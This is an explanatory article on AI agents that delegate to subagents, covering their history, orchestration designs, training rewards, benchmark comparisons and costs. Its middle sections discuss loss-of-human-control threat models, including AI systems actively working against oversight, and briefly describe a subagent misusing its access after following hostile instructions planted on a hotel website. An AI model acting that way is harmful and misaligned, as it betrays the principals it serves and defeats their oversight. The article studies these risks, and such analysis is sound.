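# AI agents that delegate to one another: automation gains and loss of human control

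## What are delegating agents, and how did personal assistants turn into them?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a code runner. A delegating agent also hands parts of the job to other agents. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, a term borrowed from law and economics. As of late 2026, several companies offer delegating agents, mostly to programmers. Two predictions about these agents have become common: that they will take over a large share of paid work, and that people will lose control of what the agents do on their behalf.

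### A model in a loop

A present-day agent contains a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. The model's behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set by training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this training in stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over an immense collection of examples, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer or answers that a computer can check. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand, and developers cannot fully predict what a finished model will do.

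A model alone only produces text. Developers make it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a goal, usually a sentence or two from the user, and a list of tools. The model's output names a tool and the inputs for it. The scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This loop can continue without a person until the output marks the job as finished or the loop reaches a limit. Long jobs generate more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffolding usually keeps notes in a separate memory.

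How much control a person gives up depends on what the loop lets the model do. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides the possibilities into levels. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's text. At the next levels, the model chooses between branches that a programmer wrote, then which function to run and with what inputs, then whether to continue, which leaves people in control only of which functions exist. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code, and the paper lists the "System" as being in control. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people grows with each level and that nobody should build the highest. Read literally, that description would include coding agents already in daily use, but their fuller definition also requires that the code go beyond predefined constraints, so an agent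 that can only run code in a sealed-off environment presumably falls below the highest level.

### From assistants to delegating agents

The idea of delegating to software is much older than today's agents. In 1995 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, observed that computers did nothing until somebody pressed a key or moved a mouse, a style of use known as direct manipulation. In *Intelligent Software*, she argued that it would have to give way to delegation because people had too little attention for the amount of software and data around them. The agents of the time were modest. One monitored how its user handled email, detected that messages containing the word "meeting" were always forwarded to an assistant, and offered to forward them automatically. The user gave up only the decision of where to send routine messages. Maes nonetheless expected that people would stop "exercising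 complete control" and taking responsibility for the computer's every move. She left open whether they should answer for what their agents did.

It came up again in 1997, in two public debates between Maes and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who had coined the term direct manipulation. Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, disagreed mainly about responsibility. Shneiderman held that people can be responsible for decisions when they feel in control of the software, and he wanted better displays, with thousands of items on the screen and immediate feedback. Maes answered that drivers don't mind leaving the details of a repair to a mechanic, provided the car works afterwards. On this view, a software agent resembles a travel agent who knows the customer's preferences and buys a ticket accordingly.

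Maes's group had by then built something close to the agents of 2026, on a small scale. In Kasbah, an online marketplace that about 200 people had tested, a user could tell an agent to sell a CD within two months, starting at $12, accepting no less than $9, and lowering the price only near the end. The agent then haggled with other people or their agents. The user set the limits but left the final price, within that $3 range, to the software.

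Kasbah's agents could do only one thing, whereas the chat assistants that spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 could respond to nearly any request in ordinary language, though only with words. Suppose a researcher has to attend a three-day conference abroad and asks such an assistant to organise the trip. It advises arriving the evening before, staying within walking distance of the venue and allowing an hour for the airport. The researcher still compares fares, chooses and pays, but no longer draws up the options, and may never consider the night train if the assistant leaves it out.

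In spring 2023 two small projects removed the need for a new instruction at each step. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, posted a program called Auto-GPT on 30 March, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, followed with BabyAGI. Kahn (2023) explains in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that such programs ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a continuous loop, linking one prompt to the next. The user supplied a goal and the program came up with its own tasks. Our researcher would have typed "get me to the conference for under $1,500" and left the steps to the program, though the trip would probably not have happened. A reviewer at Tom's Hardware tried both programs, found no practical use that they handled well, and complained that they kept going long after taking a wrong path. Kahn listed the immediate hazards as large bills from OpenAI,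 since every turn of the loop cost money, and purchases or appointments that the user had never intended.

Agents next gained the ability to operate a user's computer. In October 2024 Anthropic began public testing of a feature that let its Claude model move a cursor and click buttons after receiving screenshots of the user's desktop, and OpenAI planned an agent code-named Operator for early 2025, according to Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*. Such an agent can, in principle, book the conference trip by opening the airline's site, filling in the form and paying with the researcher's card. Silvio Savarese, chief scientist for AI research at the software company Salesforce, described nearly the same task to the magazine, including the window seat and the peanut allergy, and stressed that the agent would have to switch to another airline if the best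 flight were full. The researcher now leaves that decision to the agent and may learn of the change from the receipt.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the agents released in 2025 could not yet plan and book a trip, because they failed more often on longer tasks. Programmers were already delegating work to agents by then. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that the share of interactions in which users delegated a task to its coding agent, Claude Code, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August. People who delegate this way give short, vague instructions, so as well as doing the work, the agent decides what the request means, how to carry it out, and what to report back.

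By 2026 agents were handing work to other agents. Bengio and colleagues describe literature reviews in which a lead agent splits the question and assigns the pieces to subagents, which search in parallel. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both let an agent pass programming work to parallel subagents (Zhang, 2026, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*). Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documents a feature in which named agents split a task and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work. At Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, large groups of agents built a web browser and the database program SQLite from scratch, according to *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026).

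For the conference trip, an orchestrator (the agent that splits the job and combines the results) would give flights to one subagent, the hotel to another and the university's expense rules to a third. The flight subagent might then negotiate with an agent that the airline runs, and the hotel subagent with the hotel's. These negotiations are hypothetical, but Google has published one protocol for messages between agents and another for payments by agents. The researcher no longer decides how to divide the job, who does each part or what instructions each of them receives. Some of the agents also have a different principal, such as the airline, which would like to sell the more expensive seat.

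*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes decomposition, which breaks a job into subtasks, from delegation, which also assigns authority to act and responsibility for the result. Delegation therefore raises the question of who answers for a failure. Economists have long studied a version of this difficulty as the principal-agent problem, in which the party who does the work may have different motives from the party who ordered it and may withhold information. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents have no hidden agenda, but note that an agent can still go wrong by pursuing a badly specified objective to the letter. They expect the situation to change once agents routinely deal with other agents whose principals and aims they do not know.

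A principal can give up a decision without losing control, however. The Kasbah seller never chose the price but could still withdraw the CD. Principals keep control as long as they can understand what the agents are doing, correct it, and stop it early enough to make a difference.

### The two claims

The automation claim is that agents will do a large share of the work that people are now paid for, at lower cost and at a quality the customer accepts. The automation gain is the extra output or the money saved, and people use the term at three scales without always saying which they mean. For a task, the gain is the afternoon the researcher did not spend on airline websites, minus the time spent checking the bookings. For a job, an agent that takes over half of the tasks need not replace half of the workers, because a university's travel coordinator, for example, books flights but also argues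 with insurers and helps stranded professors. For the economy, the gain is a rise in total output, which requires that many firms adopt the agents and that people put the freed hours to good use.

We can't infer much about employment in an occupation from whether AI can perform tasks within it. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI systems can technically perform or complement tasks within them. They also cite research from the United States and Denmark that found no relationship between an occupation's exposure and its overall employment, although other studies found employment declines among early-career workers.

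The hope of handing work to machines is ancient. Aristotle, whom Mitchell and colleagues quote, thought that masters would need no slaves if every instrument could do its own work on command. In 1995 Maes predicted that "almost anyone" would have the kind of support staff that only a privileged few enjoyed. In 2023 Nakajima set out to build a company that GPT-4 would run by itself, but he told Kahn he had concluded that the program worked better as an agent for particular tasks. Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind told Scientific American that agents would free people from mundane tasks and leave them more room for relationships and personal growth. Except for Nakajima's company, these are claims about tasks and who does them, and none includes an estimate of the effect on the economy.

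The loss-of-control claim is that, as decisions pass from people to agents and from those agents to others, people will no longer be able to understand, correct or stop what the agents do in time to matter. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, and his colleagues trace the worry to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, applied it to the programs of 2023, telling Kahn that it was "easy to imagine scenarios where they would be difficult to control". Bengio told Scientific American that there was "a really clear path" from agents that plan well to loss of human control. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports a milder statement he made in 2026: "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight". That is close to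 true by definition, but it still has to be shown that less oversight leads to loss of control, and it matters a great deal which grade of loss is meant.

- **Local failure.** An agent does something wrong and people notice too late to prevent the harm. The flight subagent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week, and the researcher finds out at check-in. The damage is real and it ends there. In a study of 73 experienced users, Mittal and colleagues found that the failures people rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.
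- **Nominal control.** People remain formally in charge but cannot change the outcome. Imagine that agents arrange all of a university's travel and one officer approves the bookings. The officer cannot reconstruct how the agents chose them, the alternatives have sold out, and nobody on the staff remembers how to do the work by hand. Refusing to sign would only leave people at home.
- **Lasting loss.** AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This is the definition that Bengio and colleagues use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar one, and adds that people could bring such a loss about deliberately, by releasing highly agentic systems. No conference trip illustrates it.

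Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, use a different scale, which sorts cases by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. Their "deviation" covers the ticket booked for the wrong week. Their "bounded" loss covers great damage that people can contain with some sacrifice. Their "strict" loss means an outcome as final as human extinction, which is narrower than lasting loss as defined above. They leave out nominal control because they consider gradual human disempowerment too uncertain to include.

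Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, leave it out too. They distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system works against human oversight, from passive loss, in which people hand over important decisions until these become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. They examine only active loss. After reviewing 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025, they call it "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the loss. Their conclusion therefore does not cover nominal control, the first bad outcome that ordinary, well-behaved delegation would lead to if it led to any.

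One of the loosest definitions of loss of control comes from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote. It covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which already includes the case of the researcher's ticket.

Bengio combines the two claims in one argument. He told Scientific American that agents will be useful and their economic value will grow, and that by the time governments understand the danger, that value may make the agents impossible to stop. The argument needs both claims to be true, but either can be true without the other. Auto-GPT could run up a bill without finishing anything useful, while a firm might save a lot of money with agents that it can switch off at any time.

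## How does an agent divide a job and hand out the parts?

An orchestrator delegates the same way it searches the web, by naming a tool and filling in the inputs. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) shows the two tools that the Chinese company Moonshot AI gave its model for this purpose. One creates a subagent from a name and a system prompt, the standing text that sets out the subagent's role. The other assigns a task to an existing subagent. The subagent then runs its own loop of model and tool calls, and when it finishes, the orchestrator receives a single message.

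In one demonstration, a user supplied 32 videos containing 24 hours of gameplay from *Black Myth: Wukong* and asked for a web page with a timeline of events and the moments when the player's level rose. The orchestrator listed the files, created 32 subagents, and gave each one a video and a place to save its findings. Each subagent extracted still frames and wrote up what happened. The orchestrator read the write-ups, picked highlights, created nine more subagents to cut short clips, and built the page.

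### The steps of a delegation

An orchestrator starts by splitting the job, and it can easily split one that has no separate parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from PlanCraft, a test in which agents make objects in the game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In a team with an orchestrator, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting. The same arrangement suited a financial analysis, in which one agent read the news, another read company filings and a third studied operations, because none of them had to wait for the others. A conference trip falls between these cases. Subagents can look up flights and expense rules at the same time, but the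 one booking the hotel needs the arrival date.

The orchestrator also has to choose who does each part. In Kimi's case every subagent runs on a version of the same model, so the orchestrator only has to write a role for each. In *AOrchestra* (2026) the orchestrator also picks the model, since a cheap one may be good enough for a simple lookup. The orchestrator in *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) first decides whether the task needs a team, one agent or just a single model's answer. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable delegator may overestimate a weaker agent and give it an unsuitable part. Asking the weaker agent what it can do won't help much, because current models tend to be overconfident.

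The instruction matters more than it would between colleagues, because a subagent may know nothing else about the job. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and creates parallel subagents to carry it out. These subagents don't know the others exist, according to *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* in the newsletter theaiengineer. Early versions of the lead agent could give instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". With so little detail, subagents duplicated one another's work, left gaps or failed to find what they needed, according to a summary by the software company ZenML. In response, Anthropic had the lead agent specify an objective, an output format, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of the task.

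A subagent receives context and permissions along with its instruction. If the orchestrator passes on too little context, the hotel subagent may book a room above the university's expense limit. If it passes on too much, irrelevant text competes for the model's attention and private information spreads further than necessary. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent hand over only the subset of its own access that the subtask requires. The hotel subagent might get the travel dates and a spending cap, but not the researcher's mailbox. If it had the mailbox, it could follow hostile instructions planted on a hotel's website and misuse its legitimate access, which security specialists call the confused deputy problem. Kimi's two delegation tools have no field for permissions. The orchestrator can describe a subagent's limits in the system prompt, but this doesn't enforce them.

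A delegator can follow the intermediate steps or wait for the result. Following the steps takes more resources but catches trouble earlier. Kimi's orchestrator waits, but with a step limit. In one test of web research, each subagent could make at most 100 tool calls. Anthropic's post, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his blog, shows why limits are useful. Early agents started 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted one another with updates. If a subagent stalls, the orchestrator can give the task to another, although Tomašev and colleagues note that the task may then be passed back and forth between two barely qualified agents.

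Checking is easy to skip because a finished report looks much the same whether or not it is right. In the abridged transcript of the video job, the orchestrator confirms that the write-ups exist and reads them, but no step compares a timestamp with the video. One remedy is to use a separate reviewer. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend starting it with a fresh context, since an agent that did not choose the design can criticise it without contradicting its own work. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may still miss the same errors.

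Finally, an agent has to combine the parts. Anthropic's published prompts require the lead agent to write the final report itself and leave the citations to another agent, according to notes on the website jc-aiwiki. Combining the parts can introduce mistakes even if each part was correct. For example, the flight subagent might find a cheap flight that arrives at 23:40, while the hotel subagent finds a hotel whose front desk closes at 22:00. Both did what the orchestrator asked, but only the orchestrator has both facts and can notice the conflict.

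### What else changes hands

*AOrchestra* represents a delegation as four choices: instruction, context, tools and model. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) uses nearly the same list but replaces the model with a budget. These lists are enough to get a subtask done, but they leave out most of what Tomašev and colleagues mean by delegation. In their full definition, accountability moves along with authority and responsibility, and the parties need clear roles, limits and intentions, and grounds to trust each other.

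An agent can transfer authority, responsibility and accountability separately. The hotel subagent has authority if it may charge the researcher's card, and responsibility if getting a room is its job. It is accountable if somebody can make it answer for booking the wrong one. Accountability is a poor fit for software because a subagent has no money or reputation of its own to lose. Unless someone builds a substitute, accountability falls back on the people or companies behind the subagent.

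Tomašev and colleagues propose such a substitute. Suppose agent A delegates a job to B, B delegates part of it to C, and C's mistake costs A money. A would hold B liable, and B would seek compensation from C. A would also check B's work directly and rely on signed records to confirm that B had checked C's. Agents would post deposits that they could lose for bad work, and build up a history that later customers could inspect. The paper does not test this design on working agents.

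The paper gives more immediately useful guidance on which tasks to hand over. It lists eleven features of a task: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resources required, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, how much background it needs, and how subjective success is. Verifiability and reversibility matter most for safety because they determine whether anyone will notice a mistake and be able to undo it.

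Verifiability is about how much work it takes to check a result. A mathematical proof in a formal language is at one extreme, because a computer can check every line and the customer need not trust whoever wrote it. Open-ended research is near the other extreme. To be sure that a literature review hasn't missed an important study, someone would have to redo much of the search.

Reversibility is how far someone can undo a subtask's effects. The researcher can throw away a draft email but cannot reliably take back one that an agent has sent. Deleting a database and executing a financial trade are also hard or impossible to undo. Tomašev and colleagues would let the delegator automatically reassign a reversible subtask that fails, but would have the system stop or call a person if the failed subtask is irreversible and critical.

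A task can be easy to check and still be dangerous to delegate. A ticket for the wrong week is easy to spot, but if the ticket is non-refundable, the check is useful only before the purchase. A careful orchestrator would therefore split "buy a ticket" into proposing a ticket and paying for it, with a check in between.

Tomašev and colleagues turn verifiability into a general rule, which they call "contract-first decomposition". An agent should delegate a subtask only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise keep splitting it until the available tests can check each piece. This suits software, where a programmer can write a test for each function. The rule seems harder to apply to the literature review, because an agent can check that every quotation appears in its source and the review can still be misleading. Writing specifications and checking results also takes effort,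 and they accept that an agent should simply do short, routine, low-stakes tasks itself.

### Five ways to connect the agents

Kim and colleagues describe an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents and E is the environment they act in, such as websites and files. C is the communication pattern, which specifies which agents can send messages to which others. Ω is the orchestration policy, which determines how the system combines outputs, whether an orchestrator can overrule a subagent, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the work stops.

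On each turn of its loop, an agent chooses an action based on its history so far, αₜ = π(hₜ), and the environment returns an observation, oₜ = E(αₜ). The tools available to the agent limit its authority, but this description does not include who the principal is or who is responsible for the result.

Changing C and Ω produces the five arrangements that Kim and colleagues compare. In the table, k is the number of steps each agent takes and n is the number of agents doing the work. The last column shows roughly how the number of model calls grows.

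| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | How the work comes together | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | One agent does everything in one loop | k |
| Independent agents | Each agent reports to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | nk |
| Orchestrator with subagents | The orchestrator and each subagent | The orchestrator assigns, reviews and combines over r rounds | rnk |
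| Peers | Every agent and every other agent | The agents debate for d rounds and settle on an answer | dnk |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each subagent, plus some subagents with each other | The orchestrator combines work that subagents have discussed | rnk, plus the exchanges between peers |

With three agents, ten steps each and two rounds, independent agents make 30 calls and the other arrangements make 60 or more, compared with about 10 for a single agent. The benefit of the extra calls depends on the task, but each arrangement has a typical weakness. Independent agents can't correct one another. An orchestrator can catch a subagent's error, but everything must pass through it, and if it misunderstands the goal, the whole team will too. Peers avoid that bottleneck but send many more messages, and it can be difficult to work out afterwards which of them settled a question. A hybrid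 lets subagents resolve details directly, such as the hotel's closing time, while one agent still has the final say.

### Auctions and agents with other owners

An orchestrator that creates its own subagents has rough information about what they can do. Delegating to an unfamiliar agent is harder, and computer scientists were working on a version of this problem long before language models. In the contract net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a program announces a task, other programs submit bids based on their capabilities, and the announcer awards the task to the most suitable bidder. The winner can split its task and announce the pieces in turn. No program needs a complete list of what the others can do, because suitable programs respond to the announcement.

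Tomašev and colleagues want to revive the auction for AI agents. They argue that central registries of agents are unlikely to scale, and prefer markets where agents or people bid for tasks. Unlike Smith's programs, a language model can also negotiate in ordinary language before committing. But Smith's programs cooperated on a shared problem, whereas a bidder on an open market might exaggerate its abilities to win the work, so the proposal adds certificates of skill to the deposits and work histories.

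Agents with different owners also need a common format for finding and addressing each other. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) provides one. An agent's owner publishes a machine-readable card that lists the agent's skills, its web address and how to log in. Another agent can read the card, send a task and receive updates on its progress. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) instead connects agents to tools and data. Neither protocol can guarantee that an agent is as good as its card suggests.

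### Training a model to delegate

Developers can teach a model to delegate with a prompt, as Anthropic did, or by training it. They usually train it with reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good outcomes. Chenchen Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. The public documents on Codex and Claude Code do not show whether OpenAI and Anthropic trained these systems to coordinate.

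When a team fails, it is hard to tell whether the orchestrator gave a bad order or a subagent carried out a good one badly. Moonshot avoided the problem by freezing the subagents' weights and training only the orchestrator. Its reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. With that term alone, training tended to end in what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. The term r_parallel therefore rewards creating subagents. Because the orchestrator could earn that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. It can still reward pointless subtasks, since subagents can complete those too. Moonshot reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only the result counted.

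Moonshot also limited the time a team could take, which it measured in critical steps. For each stage of the job, it added the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 10 and 40 steps. The stage takes 41 critical steps: 1 for the orchestrator and 40 for the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator divides the same 60 steps evenly among the three, the total falls to 21. If it adds a fourth subagent but leaves the long subtask whole, the total stays at 41. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

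Later projects have tried other ways of assigning credit. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains the main agent and its subagents together, and credits subagents according to what their reports contributed. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* uses feedback from the subagents to improve the orchestrator's orders. *E³-Orch* (2026) again trains only the orchestrator, but tries out alternative decisions and scores the cost and whether each plan is complete enough to execute. *s³* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to peers, in teams of four agents that explore a problem without a central controller.

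Zhang divides what an orchestrator has to learn into five decisions: when to create a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. In a collection of 84 works up to early May 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly trained the decision to stop. A gap that matters more for control is that the delegation rewards in Kimi K2.5 and *E³-Orch* have no term for limiting a subagent's authority to what it needs. They cover results, completed or well-formed plans, and either parallel work or cost.

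### One request, 781 agents

Moonshot's swarms can have many subagents but few levels of delegation. Zhang reports that Kimi K2.5 could run up to 100 subagents and its successor K2.6 up to 300, but in the K2.5 setup only the orchestrator has the tools to create them. Tomašev and colleagues also consider recursive delegation, in which an agent receives both a task and the authority to delegate parts of it.

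The number of agents grows quickly when agents that receive work also delegate it. Suppose a person gives a request to one agent, which hands work to five others, each of which hands work to five more, and so on until work has been handed down four times. The total is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 agents. The person writes one instruction, and the 156 agents above the bottom level write the other 780.

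The person waiting for the answer may hardly notice how many agents are involved. If each agent takes ten steps of its own and all the branches run in parallel, the agents take 7,810 steps in total, but the job takes only as long as the 50 steps along a single branch. A fifth level would add 3,125 agents and lengthen the wait by ten steps.

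## When does a team of agents do better than one agent?

A pyramid of 781 agents can finish in the time of 50 steps only if all its branches run at once, and most jobs contain some work that has to happen in order. Suppose that 80% of a job can run in parallel and that a single agent would need 100 hours for the whole. With 100 agents, the parallel part shrinks from 80 hours to 0.8, but the rest still takes 20. The team needs 20.8 hours, so it is about 4.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call the general formula Amdahl's law:

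speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the job that can run in parallel and n is the number of agents. In this example, ten agents give a speed-up of 3.6, and no number of agents could reach 5. The formula leaves out the time that agents spend on instructions and messages, so a real team will gain less.

Errors also accumulate over long jobs. If a job has ten steps, each succeeds 95% of the time and a single failure ruins the result, the job succeeds 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. If a checker catches and repairs four in five errors, each step fails 1% of the time instead of 5%, and the job succeeds 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time. The calculation is the same whether one agent takes all ten steps or ten agents take one each. But a team usually has more steps, because each hand-off is another step that can fail, and more points at which someone can check the work.

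The calculation favours the checker because it assumes that errors are unrelated and that the checker never spoils a correct step. Still, checkers can make a large difference in practice. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how agents fail, describes a test in which models had to plan multi-day trips under many constraints. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models raised that to about 10%, and adding separate programs to verify and criticise the plans raised it to about 65% in the best case.

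A team can also make more attempts than one agent. If one agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The extra attempts help only if somebody can pick out the successful one. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2026 study of ten leading agents in which extra attempts did not reliably improve results, partly because the agents could not tell which attempt had worked. Attempts by copies of one model are also far from independent, because the copies tend to share blind spots.

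### Small teams on an equal budget

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams of up to four agents on the same tasks. The April 2026 version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one benchmark and one of the five arrangements described earlier, from a single agent to a hybrid. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the newest, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and limit on total rounds of reasoning, so each member of a team got fewer rounds than an agent working alone.

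The table gives average success rates for three of the arrangements.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
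| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench | System administration and similar work | 34% | 35% | 28% |

A team led by an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on the financial analysis, while independent agents scored 70% lower than a single agent on the Minecraft tasks. Teams of peers had the best results on web research and office work, with gains of 9.2% and 5.6%. Averaged over all benchmarks and team arrangements, the effect of using a team was −0.3%.

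The contrast between finance and Minecraft comes from whether the parts of the task have to wait for one another, as they did for the diorite wall. Under a fixed budget, a team that splits a sequence of dependent steps sends messages in rounds that a single agent would use to work on the task. Difficulty does not explain the contrast, because Kim and colleagues gave the two benchmarks almost equal complexity scores, 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

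Teams also helped less where a single agent already did well, and the gains tended to disappear once it succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, presumably because there were fewer failures to fix while the overhead of coordination remained. This threshold is rough. OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone on the financial benchmark, slightly above the threshold, yet reached 79% with an orchestrator. On Terminal-Bench, single agents scored well below it, and an orchestrator still made the results worse. If this tendency holds for newer models, teams will keep losing their advantage on familiar tasks as single agents improve, and will be most useful on tasks that a single agent usually fails.

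In the study's best-known result, Kim and colleagues found that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, peers 7.8 times, hybrids 5.1 times and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Counted in failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. It could not have been 17 times, because single agents already failed about 53% of the time.

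Central checking still looks worthwhile, since teams with an orchestrator beat the independent agents on five of the six benchmarks. But an orchestrator also assigns the work, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of checking. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures of coordination, such as efficiency, error amplification had no statistically significant effect on success.

They also fitted a statistical model to predict how well a configuration would do. It explained about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373) among configurations left out of the fitting. A much simpler version that used only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360. The other terms, most of them about coordination, therefore added almost nothing to the accuracy of the predictions.

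The full model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the left-out configurations, compared with 54% for a model based on ability alone and 20% for a random choice. A developer could reasonably use it to decide between a team and a single agent on work like the six benchmarks. It's a weaker guide to unfamiliar work, because the left-out configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest.

Giving a team and a single agent equal budgets is the right way to test whether coordination itself helps, but it leaves out two of the main reasons for using a team. The first is speed, since a customer with a deadline may be willing to pay four times as much for an answer in a quarter of the time. The second is that a team can make good use of a larger budget than one agent can, because a single agent's input eventually fills up with its own notes, while each subagent starts with an almost empty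 one. An experiment that caps total spending cannot show how much a team would gain from a larger budget, and one with at most four agents cannot show what happens with thousands.

The budgets were also not perfectly equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of rounds, but they report that coordination still raised token use to between 1.6 and 6.2 times that of a single agent for the same performance, depending on the arrangement. Tokens are the word fragments that companies use to measure and bill a model's text.

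### What teams cost and how they fail

Anthropic's 2025 account of its research system describes how a team performed without a cap on tokens. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with subagents running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal test of research questions. But the company also found that teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. A team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, which is close to what Kim and colleagues measured for orchestrators.

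Anthropic also reported that on a public test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. This suggests much of the team's advantage came from using more tokens. Dividing the work was still useful because it let the system use that many tokens on one question. Models and prices have changed a lot since then, so the 90.2% figure is not a reliable forecast for a current system.

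In 2025, Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into fourteen types, and people who classified the same failures independently agreed closely. The types form three groups: poor specification of the task, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. On the conference trip, the orchestrator might fail to pass on the university's spending limit, the flight subagent might change the arrival date without telling the hotel subagent, or nobody might compare the two bookings before paying.

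The same types of failure keep turning up, though a list of them cannot show whether a single agent would have done better. Albayaydh and colleagues found that several papers had independently arrived at overlapping categories, and that adding more scaffolding did not always make agents more reliable. They also point out that specialists in multi-agent systems treated communication and the overhead of coordination as central problems long before language models. Agents now receive their roles in ordinary language, which leaves more room for misunderstanding than a fixed protocol.

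Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, measured how token use changes as a team grows. Teams of 1 to 32 agents built web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue, with the same model and instructions. The number of tokens per agent fell until teams reached around eight agents, then rose.

Wu and colleagues describe eight as the most efficient team size, but they use a peculiar measure of efficiency, the number of tokens per agent. If a team divides a fixed amount of work among more agents, each will use fewer tokens even when the division saves nothing. The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, so one agent would have been cheapest. The experiment on team size did not measure the quality of the applications, so we don't know whether the extra tokens improved them. The more useful finding is that, beyond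 about eight agents, the total grew faster than the team did.

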